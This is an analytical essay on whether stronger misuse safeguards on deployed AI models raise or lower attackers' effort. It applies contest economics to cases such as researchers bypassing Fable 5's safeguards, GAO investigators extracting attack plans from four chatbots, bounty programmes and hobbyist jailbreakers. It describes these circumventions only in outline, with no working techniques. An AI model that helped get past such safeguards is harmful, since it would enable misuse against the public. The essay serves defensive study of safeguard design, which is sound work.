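# Whether stronger safeguards on a deployed AI model reduce or increase attackers' effort

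## Background: safeguards, jailbreaks and strategic substitutes

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards to keep people from doing harm with them. Some people try to get past these safeguards, for reasons ranging from curiosity to espionage. When a developer strengthens the safeguards on a deployed model, it changes what these people can gain from trying, and they may make fewer attempts, make more, or move to another model. Economists developed terms for this kind of interaction in the 1980s to describe competing firms. In their terms, a safeguard is a strategic substitute for the attacker's effort if it lowers the payoff to trying harder, and a strategic complement if it raises that payoff.

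The question came up in practice in June 2026, after the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Within days, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. An export-control order followed, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic restored access on July 1. The company and the administration disagreed about how much the weakness had mattered. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, while the administration pointed to a report from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*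 (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

The 99% figure describes one technique against one filter. It doesn't measure what people do once that technique stops working. Some give up, some work longer to find another way, and some take the request elsewhere. If a developer expects attackers to give up but they become more persistent, the filter provides less protection than its test results suggest, and it still refuses some requests from ordinary users.

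### Safeguards on a deployed model

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. The institute distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a person with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, from access safeguards, which deny that person access. Maintenance safeguards keep both effective as new attacks appear.

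Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that uses the safeguards they expect leading companies to use. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It also runs input and output filters, usually called "classifiers", which are separate AI systems that read each request and answer and block what looks harmful. If a user keeps making suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. In egregious cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also pays for reports of successful attacks and retrains the model and its filters on them every 24 hours.

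Another safeguard is monitoring after the fact, which looks for patterns of misuse across past conversations. Anthropic uses it on Fable 5 alongside filters, safety training and access controls. The best-known results are probably those for filters. In tests of Anthropic's first generation of filters, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% on an unguarded model.

Safeguard investment, written d from here on, is what the developer spends on all of this. It excludes some measures that the industry also counts as protection. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, includes filtering dangerous material from training data, which happens before there is a deployed model to attack, and helping governments and other defenders, which strengthens defenses outside the model.

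### Jailbreaks and the people who look for them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests that are very likely harmless, some of which filters usually block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

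The threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal" is partly a matter of convention. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that ranks models by how hard they are to misuse, sets it in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) at success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, requiring an automatic or trivial procedure that turns any question into an input to which the model responds just as it would with no restrictions. CNAS uses the term for text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Below, a universal jailbreak is one that works on most requests in a whole area of harm. Breadth matters to attackers because a universal jailbreak, once found, can be reused for later questions. Someone whose project needs fifty answers may get only one or two of them from a narrow jailbreak.

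No developer can rule out jailbreaks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes covert tests in spring 2026 in which its investigators sought plans for physical attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Safeguards on all four platforms responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. For the attackers who matter most, a safeguard therefore mainly changes how much work success takes and how likely it is, so it is worth studying how much work they choose to do.

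Attacker effort, written a, is the time, money and attempts that a person or group spends on getting prohibited help from the model. Curious users spend minutes seeing what the model will do. Security researchers spend far more, often at the developer's invitation and for a reward. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers people with harmful aims, reporting on operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible were suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they show the range of attackers but not how common each type is. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example, by contrast, is a lone novice with less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues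 use a distribution of how much time different novices would put in, and they count only projects of more than two weeks as misuse attempts.

### From competing firms to a developer and an attacker

The terms "strategic substitute" and "strategic complement" come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1985. The three economists studied how a firm's action in one market changes its competitors' behaviour in another. They found that the effect depends on how the other firms' marginal profit changes when one firm competes more aggressively by cutting its price or raising its output. Marginal profit here means the extra profit the other firms would make from being slightly more aggressive themselves. If it falls, the firms' products are strategic substitutes, and if it rises, they are strategic complements.

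In a simple example, two firms with no production costs sell the same product at a price of 120 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. Firm 1 earns q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂), so its marginal profit is 120 − 2q₁ − q₂, which falls by one for each unit firm 2 adds. Firm 1 does best by producing 50 when firm 2 produces 20, and 40 when firm 2 produces 40. Outputs are strategic substitutes here because each firm does best by producing less when its rival produces more.

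Now suppose two firms with similar products set prices instead, and firm 1 sells 120 − 2p₁ + p₂ units. Firm 1's best price is 40 when its rival charges 40, and 35 when its rival cuts to 20. Firm 1 responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so the two prices are strategic complements.

In both examples the firms sell substitute goods, products like butter and margarine, where a higher price for one leads buyers to switch to the other. Strategic substitution concerns rivals' incentives rather than buyers' choices, and as the two examples show, it may be present or absent when the goods are substitutes. Bulow and colleagues showed that it can also be present or absent whether firms compete on price or on quantity, depending on the shape of demand.

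The same confusion can arise with AI models. Two models may well be substitute goods to an attacker, who turns to one when the other refuses. This is displacement, not strategic substitution. The word "complement" can also mislead. When the Frontier Model Forum describes its members' safeguards as "complementary layers", it means that a developer's own measures make up for one another's weaknesses. Those layers together can still be a strategic substitute for the attacker's effort.

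When the players are a developer and an attacker instead of firms, the test is whether another unit of safeguard lowers or raises the attacker's gain from another unit of effort. Both can happen with the same kind of filter, as an invented example shows. Suppose success is worth $10,000 to an attacker, a day of work costs $1,000, and the chances of success are as follows.

| Filter | Chance after one day | Chance after two days | Value of the second day |
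|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | $900 |
| Moderate | 30% | 51% | $2,100 |
| Strong | 2% | 4% | $200 |

With no filter, an attacker rarely needs a second day of work, so it isn't worth the effort. With a moderate filter, the second day is worthwhile because there is a good chance that the first day fails and the second succeeds. Moving from no filter to a moderate one is therefore a strategic complement to effort. Moving from a moderate filter to a strong one is a strategic substitute, because the second day is again not worth the effort. Neither is the first, so this attacker would stay away.

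In published models of attack and defence, too, stronger defences can either reduce or increase attackers' effort. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) treats cybersecurity as an arms race in AI spending, in which the attacker's AI wears down the defences it meets. Each unit of attack wears down more when there is more defence in place, and through this channel the defender's spending raises the attacker's incentive to spend.

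Two firms in the same market are in similar positions, so each usually responds to the other in the same way. A developer and an attacker want opposite things, so their responses can differ. A filter may discourage the attacker's effort, while a wave of attacks may encourage the developer to build more filters. Unless stated otherwise, "substitute" and "complement" here refer to the effect of safeguards on the attacker's incentive.

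### The cross-partial and the best response

Write U(a, d) for the attacker's payoff, the expected gain from effort a against safeguards d, net of what the effort costs. In the simplest case

U(a, d) = V · P(a, d) − c · a,

where V is the value of success, P(a, d) the probability of success (the success function) and c the unit cost of effort. Subscripts stand for rates of change. U_a is the gain from one more unit of effort. U_aa is the change in that gain as effort grows, and it is negative when returns diminish, that is, when each further hour adds less than the one before.

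The cross-partial, U_ad, measures how the attacker's gain from one more unit of effort changes when the developer adds one more unit of safeguard. Safeguards are a strategic substitute for effort where U_ad is negative and a strategic complement where it is positive. In the simplest case, U_ad equals V · P_ad because the cost term does not depend on d. The attacker's best response, a∗(d), is the effort that maximizes U given d.

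With diminishing returns, the sign of the cross-partial fixes the direction in which the best response moves. The argument takes three lines. At an interior optimum, where the attacker makes some effort but could make more, the last unit of effort just pays for itself:

U_a(a∗(d), d) = 0.

This stays true as d changes a little, because the attacker adjusts. Differentiating both sides with respect to d therefore gives

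U_aa · a∗′(d) + U_ad = 0,

and solving for the slope of the best response gives

a∗′(d) = −U_ad / U_aa.

Since U_aa is negative, the slope has the same sign as U_ad. Both pairs of firms fit this. When the firms choose outputs, the cross-partial is −1 and the second derivative in the firm's own output is −2, so the slope is −1/2, which matches firm 1's cut of 10 when its rival added 20. When they choose prices, the cross-partial is 1 and the second derivative in the firm's own price is −4, so the slope is 1/4, which matches the firm's cut of 5 when its rival cut its price by 20.

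The change in effort also depends on the size of U_aa. The more steeply returns to effort diminish, the less a given cross-partial changes effort. When returns are nearly constant, even a small cross-partial can change it a lot.

### Where the slope rule stops

The rule is local. It gives the direction of a small change from a particular starting point, and the sign can flip further along. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) contains a clean example ("Stackelberg" means that the defender commits first and the attacker responds). Attacker and defender race to find the same vulnerability. The defender finds vulnerabilities at rate m and repairs them at rate μ, the attacker's search has productivity r, and v and c_A are the attacker's value and unit cost. The payoff has diminishing returns throughout, and the best response is

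a∗ = (1/r) · [√(v·r·m / (c_A·μ)) − m],

or zero if the bracket is negative. Set r and μ to 1 and v/c_A to 100, and this becomes 10√m − m. At m = 4 the attacker's best effort is 16, and it climbs to 25 at m = 25. Then it declines, to 16 again at m = 64 and to nothing at m = 100, the deterrence threshold. A developer who measured the response at m = 4 and extrapolated would conclude that better discovery always provokes attackers. One who measured it at m = 64 would conclude the opposite.

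The attacker's chance of winning the race keeps falling as m rises, from 80% at m = 4 to 50% at m = 25 and 20% at m = 64. More effort from attackers therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard has failed. The formula also separates two effects that a single d combines. Faster repair (a higher μ) lowers the attacker's effort at every point short of deterrence, while faster discovery raises it at first. If the cross-partial keeps the same sign over the whole range of effort and safeguards, the direction of the effect also holds for large changes, but that has to be shown for the safeguard in question.

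The derivation also assumes that the attacker is already active. In *The Adversarial Discount*, the attacker pays a fixed cost F for making any AI investment, plus a cost per unit. F drops out on differentiation, so it doesn't affect the slope, but a large enough F keeps the attacker out entirely. The cross-partial applies only at the margin, so it can't be used to determine whether an attacker starts or quits, which depends on the total payoff.

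The derivation also assumes a single attacker with one kind of effort. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), on attacks against future mobile networks, shows how much this assumption can hide. Defences that lower the yield of known attack routes can shrink but not enlarge the set of attackers who find those routes profitable. But as the known routes get worse, a capable attacker who remains has more to gain from switching to a new one, and can justify spending more to develop it. The same defence can therefore reduce routine attacks while increasing the search for new methods, and a single measure of "attacker effort" would hide this by combining the two.

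Finally, U describes only one target. FAR.AI expects an attacker to try several other models if one refuses, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that people running malicious operations sometimes use more than one model. An attacker's effort against a well-guarded model can therefore fall to zero, as expected with a negative cross-partial, while the attacker works just as hard on other models.

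## Identifying which part of the attacker's payoff a safeguard changes

The payoff V · P(a, d) − c · a has no term for punishment. Adding one gives

U(a, d) = V · P(a, d) − c · a − K(a, d),

where K is the expected penalty, meaning the chance that the attacker suffers some punishment multiplied by what it would cost them. A safeguard can lower V or P, or raise c or K. Each of these changes leaves an attacker with fixed motives worse off, but not all of them make the attacker work less.

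Suppose a criminal wants a model to write malicious software worth $10,000 to him (V), and P is his chance of getting it. The developer runs the moderate filter from the earlier example, so each day of work has a 30% chance of success. Each day costs the criminal $1,000 (c) in lost earnings, subscriptions and replacement accounts. K, which would cover consequences such as prosecution, starts at zero.

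The attacker decides in advance how many days to work. The first day is worth $3,000 to him and the second, as before, $2,100. The next three are worth $1,470, $1,029 and $720. The fifth day is worth less to him than it would cost, so he works four days, with a 76% chance of success and an expected profit of about $3,600.

### Sorting safeguards by term

Filters and refusal training lower P. Anthropic writes that its filters make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". This describes a fall in P rather than a rise in c, because the filters reduce what an attacker can achieve in an hour without changing what that hour costs him. The distinction matters because lowering P sometimes increases effort, while raising c never does.

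Rate limits, bans and identity checks raise c. A rate limit spreads the same number of attempts over more days, a ban forces the attacker to find another account, and an identity check makes that account harder to get. Bans are difficult to classify, though, because a ban is a running expense for a criminal with a supply of disposable accounts but a penalty that can happen only once for a professional whose work depends on one verified account.

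V is what the attacker gains from success beyond what they could get anyway. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks reflects this by scoring a jailbreak partly on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. In one example, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a well-known software vulnerability. The jailbreak counts as severe in December 2021, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw then. It scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, so V can fall without any action by the developer.

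The attacker's prize can also rise. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse attacks on large numbers of AI agents that share one underlying model. In one case they consider, the prize grows in proportion to the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same.

A developer can lower V by making the outputs an attacker gets less useful. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores lower if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces how much an attacker gains by getting past the filters, though not by much if they could have asked Opus 4.8 directly.

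Fast repair also lowers V, because it shortens the time for which a jailbreak is useful. Suppose a universal jailbreak earns its owner $500 a day while it works. Cutting the developer's average time to find and fix it from 20 days to 10 lowers its value from $10,000 to $5,000. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* treats repair speed the same way, which is why faster repair always reduced effort in that model. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. However, someone who needs only a single answer loses nothing if the developer fixes the jailbreak the next day.

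Detection raises K if a punishment follows. Monitoring that identifies misuse but leads to no ban, report or lawsuit leaves K where it was.

### The sign for each term

The gain from one more unit of effort is V · P_a − c − K_a. If safeguards can affect every term, the cross-partial is

U_ad = V · P_ad + V_d · P_a − c_d − K_ad.

A safeguard that only raises the unit cost contributes −c_d, which is negative. One that only lowers the value of success contributes V_d · P_a, which is also negative because V_d is negative and more effort raises the chance of success. A penalty of k for each unit of effort makes K equal to k · a, so it works like a higher unit cost. A one-off penalty that doesn't depend on effort has a K_ad of zero. The remaining term, V · P_ad, is the effect of a lower chance of success. It can have either sign and needs its own derivation.

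For cost, value and per-attempt penalties, the result also holds for large changes and doesn't require diminishing returns. Let a₁ be the attacker's best effort at unit cost c₁, let a₂ be the best effort at a higher unit cost c₂, and write B(a) for the rest of the payoff. Each choice must be at least as good as the other at its own cost:

B(a₁) − c₁a₁ ≥ B(a₂) − c₁a₂

B(a₂) − c₂a₂ ≥ B(a₁) − c₂a₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling B gives (c₂ − c₁)(a₁ − a₂) ≥ 0, so a₂ can't be larger than a₁. The same steps for a fall in value from V₁ to V₂ give (V₁ − V₂)(P(a₁) − P(a₂)) ≥ 0, so effort can't rise in that case either.

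The criminal's choices follow this pattern.

| Change | Possible cause | Days of work | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 | $3,599 |
| Unit cost rises to $1,500 | Stricter identity checks | 2 | $2,100 |
| Value falls to $5,000 | Repair in half the time | 2 | $550 |
| Penalty of $500 per day | A fine for each day of misuse | 2 | $2,100 |
| One-off penalty of $3,000 | A fixed risk of prosecution, however often he tries | 4 | $599 |
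| One-off penalty of $4,000 | The same risk, slightly higher | 0 | $0 |

The one-off penalty works like the fixed cost in *The Adversarial Discount*. It doesn't change an attacker's effort unless it exceeds his expected profit, in which case he doesn't attack at all. A developer who measured only how hard active attackers work would therefore see no effect, even if the penalty had deterred many others.

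Many real penalties fall between these two types, because punishment can happen only once but becomes more likely with each attempt. Suppose a report to the police would cost the criminal $10,000, and he wouldn't learn of it until later. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of a report, his eleventh attempt adds about $90 to the expected penalty. At 20% it adds about $215, but at 50% it adds only about $5, because the first ten attempts have already made a report almost certain. Very good detection can therefore give someone who goes ahead anyway less reason to stop. It still discourages people from starting, since the expected penalty for the whole series of attempts is close to $10,000.

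The signs also assume that attackers can choose how much effort to put in. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's models, the attacker has a fixed amount of effort, and better detection shifts it towards irreversible harms. An organisation with a salaried hacking team may behave more like this attacker than like the criminal, at least until it sets its next budget.

### Denial and punishment

Around 1960 the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew a related distinction in military deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces an opponent that an attack would probably fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the opponent in return. Denial in this sense changes P, and punishment changes K. Some later writers use "denial" for anything that makes an attack harder or less rewarding, which includes changes to c and V.

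The broader usage covers measures that can change effort in opposite directions. Denial that raises the attacker's costs or lowers the value of success reduces effort, while denial that lowers the chance of success may increase effort among attackers who don't give up. In theory, punishment that grows with the number of attempts has a more predictable effect, but that effect depends on what attackers believe. Attackers discover a filter when it blocks them, but they can't see how often a company identifies people like them or what it does next.

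Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, users who circumvent safeguards may lose access or face "other penalties". The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but did not say how many users warranted one (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Without that figure, neither an attacker nor an outside researcher estimating K can turn the number of referrals into a probability.

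An attacker's chance of being banned can also differ greatly from the chance of being reported to the police. A Korean legal column, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, discusses an account that OpenAI suspended in June 2025 over activity related to gun violence, without telling the police. Eight months later, its user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI says the conversations met its standard for a suspension but not its higher standard for a report. The lawsuits don't depend on a jailbreak, but the two standards matter for any estimate of K because a detected attacker may be likely to lose an account but unlikely to face anything worse.

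### Attackers who value difficulty

In the cases so far, V stayed the same or fell as safeguards improved. For some people it rises, because getting past a strong safeguard is more satisfying, earns more admiration or pays a larger reward. V_d is then positive, and so is V_d · P_a. If a stronger filter also lowers P_a, the amount each extra day adds to the chance of success, effort rises only if V · P_a still increases. For example, if a filter halves P_a, a hobbyist works longer only if V more than doubles.

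Many people jailbreak models for reasons other than the output. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with those most active in online discussions of how to make language models misbehave. Most jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and one called it a game. Many were also worried about the harm these models could do. Some did it for a living, and many mentioned the social credit they got from sharing results. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. All said they had no wish to do harm, though the researchers acknowledge that people were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

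*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 28% had deliberately tried to get something that the chatbot had refused to give. Of these, 129 said they were exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, with some choosing more than one reason. The survey defined such attempts broadly enough to include one by a respondent who was writing a book with a gory scene.

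About half of these users wanted information, and a stronger safeguard doesn't raise V for that purpose. The other motives are inconclusive. Someone who enjoys the process has a low c because they mind the time less, but they may lose interest when every attempt ends in the same refusal. To show that V rises with d, researchers would have to find the same people trying harder as safeguards improve, and neither study followed people over time.

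The limited evidence on behaviour mostly points the other way. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to get AI models to break their rules. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that fewer people are able and willing to do this now that models are more robust (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The contest's online community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people engaged. The latest contest offers $300,000 in prizes, the most so far. However, contestants now attack AI agents instead of chatbots, which takes more technical skill, so some may have left because of the new task rather than the stronger safeguards.

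*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies stayed much the same while the models' answers became less toxic. Complexity doesn't fully measure effort, since a person can make a thousand simple attempts, but the finding gives little support to the idea that hobbyists try harder when safeguards get stronger.

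### What bounty programmes pay

Bounty hunters are the clearest case of attackers whose prize can rise with difficulty, because the developer sets it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier round and up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of a system it was testing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the current program, the amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, so degraded answers reduce V for a bounty hunter as well as for a criminal.

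In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). For someone interested only in the money, the larger reward would offset safeguards that halve how much an extra day of work raises the chance of success. OpenAI raised the reward for the older GPT-5.5 as well as for GPT-5.6, so it was not simply paying more for a harder target.

These sums compete with what researchers could earn from other work. OpenAI's general bug bounty now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The larger bounty raises c for a researcher who could do either kind of work, because spending a day on jailbreaks means giving up more potential income.

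Disclosure programmes often offer money or reputation, but not both. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that both companies' biology programmes require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, while Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but lets people publish once they have agreed the timing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. People who find jailbreaks may therefore prefer to publish them on social media for recognition, or may sell them on the black market for money.

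The developer is paying bounty hunters for their extra effort. If they report a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, the jailbreak has a shorter useful life, which lowers V for criminals. If they publish it before the fix, P rises for everyone who reads it.

### Safeguards that change several terms

A single safeguard often changes more than one term. For example, a filter whose flags can lead to a ban lowers P and raises c. Classifying such a safeguard means working out each part of U_ad and adding them up. For an attacker with fixed motives, the sizes of the parts matter if P_ad is positive. They don't matter if P_ad is zero or negative and any penalty grows in proportion to effort, because then no part is positive.

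With no filter, the criminal does best by working for one day, as in the earlier example. With the moderate filter alone, he works for four days, and his overall chance of success falls only from 90% to 76%. Now suppose the filter's flags also lead to bans, which cost him an extra $1,500 a day in replacement accounts and bring his daily cost to $2,500. The first day is worth $3,000 to him but the second is worth only $2,100, so he stops after one day, with a 30% chance of success. The filter blocks equally well in both cases, so the difference of 46 percentage points comes entirely from the bans discouraging further work.

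For changes this large, adding up the separate parts can give the wrong answer because V and P are multiplied together. A cut in V reduces the gain from an extra day of effort more when that day adds a lot to the chance of success. It is safer to calculate the payoff at each level of effort with and without the whole package, as in this example, and see which level is best.

The same package of safeguards can also change the payoff differently for different attackers. If a developer launches a stronger filter and a larger bounty together, P falls for everyone, but V rises only for people willing to report what they find.

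## Deriving the sign when a safeguard lowers the chance of success

A safeguard that only lowers the chance of success has two opposing effects on the value of an attacker's next hour of work. That hour is less likely to produce a jailbreak, which makes it worth less. But the earlier hours are also more likely to have failed, so the attacker is more likely to need the next one, which makes it worth more. The shape of the success function determines which effect is larger, and therefore the sign of P_ad.

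### The ratio contest

Economists often describe contests with the function

P(a, d) = a / (a + d),

which they call a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock, or a ratio contest. The units are such that equal amounts of effort and safeguards give the attacker an even chance. One more unit of effort raises the chance of success by

P_a = d / (a + d)²,

and differentiating this with respect to d gives the cross-partial:

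P_ad = 1/(a + d)² − 2d/(a + d)³ = (a − d) / (a + d)³.

This is positive when the attacker succeeds more than half the time (a > d) and negative when the attacker succeeds less than half the time (a < d).

Setting V · P_a equal to c and solving for a gives the attacker's best effort,

a∗ = √(Vd/c) − d,

or zero if that is negative. Effort rises with d until d = V/4c. At that point effort is also V/4c, so the attacker wins half the time. Beyond it effort falls, reaching zero at the deterrence threshold, d = V/c.

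Suppose success is worth 100 and a unit of effort costs 1.

| Safeguards (d) | Best effort (a∗) | Chance of success | Attacker's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The efforts and success rates match those in the vulnerability race from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The attacker's net gain falls with each row of the table, even where effort rises. Effort is 16 at both d = 4 and d = 64, so someone who counted only hours of attack couldn't tell a weak safeguard from a strong one.

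The peak depends on V/c, so the same improvement can make some attackers work harder and others give up. Here a developer raises d from 25 to 36 against three attackers.

| V/c | Effort before | Effort after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 0 | 17% | 0% |
| 100 | 25 | 24 | 50% | 40% |
| 400 | 75 | 84 | 75% | 70% |

One attacker quits and the other two succeed less often, yet total effort goes up from 105 to 108. A developer who saw only the total might think the improvement had backfired.

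### When the target is already hard to attack

The ratio contest is unrealistic in that the slightest effort is certain to succeed when there are no safeguards, so the first small safeguard always increases effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, used a version without this problem to study how a government should divide its spending between the two dangers when terrorists choose how much effort to put into an attack. They derived the same rule linking effort to the sign of the cross-partial, and proved that effort eventually shrinks towards zero if enough defence makes success impossible.

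In their main example, the chance of damage is a / [10(a + d + s)], where s is the target's inherent security before the defender spends anything. For an AI model, s could stand for how hard it is to get useful help with a harmful project when the model has no safeguards.

Leaving out the factor of ten for now, there are three cases. If V/c is no more than s, the attacker never starts. If V/c is between s and 4s, effort falls as soon as safeguards are added. If V/c is above 4s, effort rises at first and peaks at d = V/(4c) − s. For example, if V/c is 100 and s is 9, effort starts at 21 units and rises to a peak of 25 as safeguards improve. If s is 36 instead, effort starts at 24 units and only falls. Effort rises at first only if the attacker would succeed more than half the time against the unprotected target.

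The factor of ten caps the chance of damage at 10%, so effort peaks when the chance is 5% rather than 50%. An attacker who fails 94% of the time still has a 6% chance of success, which is above that peak, and so may work harder as the defence improves.

This matters for AI misuse because many harmful projects would fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose nine in ten novices would still fail in the laboratory even with all the help they want, and 6% of novices complete the project. Then 60% are getting past the safeguards, and in a ratio contest a slightly better safeguard would make them try harder. To find the sign, a developer should therefore use the chance of getting past the safeguard, not the chance of completing the whole project. Using the 6% figure would wrongly suggest that the safeguards are already well past the point where they discourage effort.

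Zhuang and Bier also considered an attacker for whom the first unit of effort is almost no burden and each further unit is a greater one. This attacker's effort approaches zero as defences improve but never reaches it, so there is no deterrence threshold. Curious users may be like this, since they can easily spare a few minutes to try.

### What a test with fixed effort leaves out

When attackers adjust their effort, a safeguard changes their success rate in two ways. Zhuang and Bier write the total effect as

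P_d + P_a · a∗′(d).

The first term is the direct effect, with effort held fixed. The second is the indirect effect of the attacker's response.

In the ratio contest with V = 100 and c = 1, another unit of safeguards at d = 4 directly lowers the success rate by 4 percentage points at the margin. But the attacker responds with 1.5 more units of effort, each of which adds one point, so the success rate falls by only 2.5 points. At d = 64, the direct effect is a fall of 0.25 points, and the attacker also cuts effort by 0.375 units, which brings the total fall to 0.625 points.

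A developer who hires testers for a fixed number of hours, before and after adding a safeguard, measures only the direct effect. In this example, the test overstates by 60% the benefit of improving a weak safeguard, while the true benefit of improving a strong one is two and a half times the measured benefit.

### The likelier winner and the likelier loser

The sign rule for the ratio contest is a case of a more general pattern. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) studied rivals who spend effort to win a prize. In a contest between two, the favourite, who is more likely to win, treats the underdog's effort as a strategic complement, relaxing if the underdog does and responding if the underdog starts catching up. The underdog treats the favourite's effort as a strategic substitute, because falling further behind leaves less reason to keep trying.

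Dixit used this to work out what happens when one side commits to its effort first. Each side wants its rival to do less. So a favourite that moves first commits to more effort than it would if both moved at once, which discourages the underdog, while an underdog that moves first commits to less, which leads the favourite to reduce its effort too.

A developer whose safeguards stop most attackers is the favourite, so strengthening them also discourages attackers' effort. If the safeguards usually fail, the developer is the underdog, and strengthening them provokes extra effort that offsets part of the gain. This reduces the return on a small improvement, but a large one could still make the developer the favourite.

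Dixit's results covered two families of success function, one that includes the ratio contest and one that adds random luck to each side's effort. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, showed that the pattern is much more general. In his model, effort improves the odds of a good performance, and whoever performs better wins. His result requires two main conditions.

One condition is that, for someone already working hard, a little more effort makes relatively more difference when the bar is high than when it is low. Most distributions that economists use satisfy this. The other is that effort works in the same way for both sides, so either could match the other's performance by spending enough, even if one has to spend more. If both conditions hold and each side has a single best response, a side's effort rises and then falls as its rival does more, peaking where the two have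 equal chances.

The second condition is doubtful for a developer and an attacker. An attacker needs to find only one gap, while the developer has to cover them all, and neither could do the other's job just by spending more. When the two sides' efforts work differently, Kirkegaard finds that the best response still has at most one peak, but the peak need not be at even odds. The favourite may then try less when the rival tries harder. He shows that Dixit's pattern still holds when one side is stronger at equal effort and gains more from trying harder, provided it values winning at least as much as the other side and has the same costs.

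Another of his examples is relevant to safeguards whose strength is limited. One side's strength starts at 1 and can't reach 2, however much it spends. If the rival's prize is worth more than 8 times its unit cost, the rival's effort rises as that strength increases over the whole range. A developer with a weak type of filter could be in this position, so that any improvement it can make leads a well-motivated attacker to work harder.

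Kirkegaard also gives an unusual distribution that reverses the pattern, so that favourites treat effort as a substitute and underdogs treat it as a complement. This shows that the pattern doesn't hold in every contest, though the distribution is unlikely to describe any safeguard.

### Functions with no interaction

Some success functions make the cross-partial zero. *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests* (2024), also by Kirkegaard, describes contestants whose effort raises their chance of a good draw instead of a bad one, like a firm searching for a capable subcontractor. Suppose a bad draw beats a good one 20% of the time. Going from a bad draw to a good one then raises the chance of winning from 20% to 50% against a rival with a good draw, and from 50% to 80% against a rival with a bad one. The gain is 30 percentage points either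 way, so neither side's best effort depends on what the other does.

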